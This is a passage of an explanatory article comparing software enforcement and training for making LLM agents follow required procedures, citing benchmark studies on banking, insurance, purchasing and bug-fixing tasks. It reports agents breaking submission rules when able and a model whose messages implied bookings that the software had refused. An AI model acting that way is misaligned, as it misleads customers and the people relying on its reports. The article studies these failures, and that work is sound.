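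A bank can also have its software enforce the order, so that the agent can't file a dispute before giving the notice. Elkoussy and Perez also used their rules this way, checking each tool call before it ran. In the milder of two settings, the program blocked a call that broke a rule and warned the agent, but let the call through if the agent immediately repeated it unchanged. In the stricter setting, the agent couldn't override a block, and the run ended after three violations of the same rule.

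The milder setting raised the compliance scores of five of the seven models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, went from 0.60 to 0.87. Part of this gain may be automatic, because a blocked call never runs, so it can't spoil the sequence. The two models that had complied best without enforcement scored slightly lower. In the stricter setting, Kimi-K2.6 fell from 0.83 to 0.72, since a run that ends early can't complete its remaining steps. In real work, stopping halfway could also cause harm, such as an incomplete transfer.

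Software can block only violations it can detect before the run ends. It can enforce "no filing before the notice", but not "the agent must eventually give the notice", because the agent can still comply until the run ends.

CXBench enforces one part of the order. In its standard mode, the agent has no tool for submitting a form. It prepares a draft and asks the customer to approve it, and the software then submits the draft if the details match what the customer approved. In the other mode, the agent submits the form itself. Yu and colleagues compared the two modes for one model, GPT-5.4:

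| Who submits the form, and which rules count | Runs that passed both checks |
|---|---|
| the software | 25 of 120 |
| the agent, with all rules | 1 of 120 |
| the agent, without the ban on submitting | 9 of 120 |
| the agent, without any rules about submission | 22 of 120 |

The drop from 25 to 1 is misleading, because the rules forbade the agent to submit anything even when it had the tool to do so. If we leave out all the rules about submission, the difference is only three runs, which could easily be due to chance. Having the software handle submission therefore didn't noticeably help the agent with its other duties, such as giving notices. But this comparison also excludes the rules that the software enforces, including the one that approval must come first. The row with 9 passes suggests that the agent often broke those rules when it could.

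The paper is also unclear about how the researchers made this comparison. According to the paper, both modes used the same recorded conversations, with no new runs. Yet the share of correct outcomes differs (64.2% and 67.5%), which would be odd if the conversations were identical.

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (Zhang, Kweon and Han, 2026) compared enforcement with weaker forms of help. The agents carried out purchasing projects with steps such as requesting quotes and choosing a supplier. Over 44 turns, a simulated user asked for steps out of order, cancelled one and mentioned finished ones again. An agent succeeded only if it completed every requested step that was due, did nothing that was blocked or cancelled, and repeated a step only when told to. The table shows success rates for ten-step projects, with 128 runs in each case.

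| What the agent had | Qwen3.6-35B | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-235B, reasoning before each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| only the conversation | 25% | 38% | 80% |
| an accurate checklist | 32% | 55% | 80% |
| an instruction each turn, such as "already done" | 68% | 84% | 88% |
| the instruction, and software that refused wrong actions | 98% | 98% | 95% |

The checklist helped less than one might expect. In one run, the user mentioned an insurance certificate that the agent had already obtained, and quoted a new order number. The agent noted that the step was checked off, then ordered the certificate again. A richer state description can't fix this failure, because the agent already had the information it needed and didn't act on it.

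The last row mostly measures the quality of the software rather than the agent. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a program that attempted everything the user asked for would score 99% behind the same gate. An agent trained behind such a gate would therefore have little reason to learn the order, and might later fail on a system without one.

Enforcing the procedure depends on a correct record of what has happened. When the researchers added errors to the gate's record, success fell from 98% to 72% with about one error per project, and to 41% with about two. In a smaller test, rewording the user's requests lowered success from 100% to 78%, because the software sometimes matched a request to the wrong step.

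A refusal can also mislead the customer. In one test, the software refused 86 of the smaller model's bookings, and in 70 of those cases the model's message still read as if it had made the booking. This no longer happened when the software reported the refusal to the agent in the same turn. A bank that blocks a filing without telling the agent could leave a customer believing that her dispute is under way.

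Zhang and colleagues also built a gate from the airline policy in tau2-bench. It raised the larger model's success rate from 39% to 54% but made no difference to the smaller model, which rarely attempted actions that broke the policy. Another test, PM-Bench, required the agent to recognise from ordinary text when a planned action was due. On this test, a gate that relied on a language model's judgment lowered the smaller model's score from 63% to 55%. The gate refused about 22 actions per run, 17 of which were due.

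None of these experiments compares training and enforcement on the same model and tasks. Still, as with the software that blocks unchecked payments, enforcement seems better for steps that a program can find in the log, such as an identity check or a customer's approval. Software can sometimes do the step itself, for example by sending the written-confirmation notice as soon as an agent opens a dispute. Training is more useful for duties that no program can reliably check at the time, such as explaining a customer's rights accurately, but the reward then depends on a judge that may miss a promise the agent made up.

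### When the procedure itself is wrong

Both methods assume that the required order is right. Elkoussy and Perez warn that a harmful procedure remains harmful even if an agent follows it perfectly.

In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) tested how the quality of a plan affects programming agents. They analysed 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix reported bugs. The standard plan had four stages: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, change the code, and check the change. In other runs, the researchers removed a stage, added one, changed the order or left out the plan.

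All four models fixed fewer bugs without a plan. Removing only the stage in which the agent reproduces the bug reduced the number of fixes more than removing the whole plan did. This result is less clear for DeepSeek-R1 because it often failed to call its tools correctly under the shortened plan. Adding a sensible stage, such as running the project's existing tests at the start, also led some models to fix fewer bugs.

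The order of the steps mattered less. When Liu and colleagues told the agents to change the code before reproducing the bug, DeepSeek-V3 fixed 196 bugs instead of 191, a gain small enough that it could be random variation. Two other models did somewhat worse. One of them, Devstral-small, often reproduced the bug first anyway, a sound decision that a reward for following the plan would have penalised.

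Even the standard plan sometimes got in the way. Each model fixed a few bugs only when it had no plan, between 4 and 16 after allowing for random variation. In the cases that the researchers examined, the plan had required a test to reproduce the bug, the agent had written a faulty test, and it had then kept changing the code to satisfy that test. Without the plan, it skipped the test and fixed the bug. (It may also have seen the solution during training.)

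In programming, the plan can remain advice because the order of steps matters only as a way to get working code. Liu and colleagues found that repeating the standard plan every five steps helped all four models, without any reward for following it. Sending the bank's notice can't be optional in this way, because the customer is entitled to it even if the dispute would succeed without it.

Not every rule in a regulated business is a legal requirement. In CXBench, the insurance rule that the agent must start by reading the policy summary comes from a company's workflow, not from the regulations that the benchmark cites. An agent that checks the reporter's authority before reading the summary may not have broken any law. Turning the whole workflow into a reward gives the company's habits the same weight as its legal duties.

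At Mohammadi's support desk, a rule that required the full standard sequence of tool calls caught all 50 runs in which the agent had called the wrong tool. But when a language model handled requests on its own, the rule also flagged 27 of the 47 runs that had passed a checker with narrower rules, such as "confirm eligibility before refunding".

An outcome check can also be too narrow. In one tau-bench task that Cao and colleagues describe, a simulated customer wanted to cancel a ticket, which the airline's policy didn't allow. GPT-5 correctly refused, then offered her a new booking, which the policy permits. She accepted but ended the conversation in the same message, so GPT-5 never made the booking and got full marks. If it had made the booking, it would have scored zero, because the test counted any change to the database as a failure.
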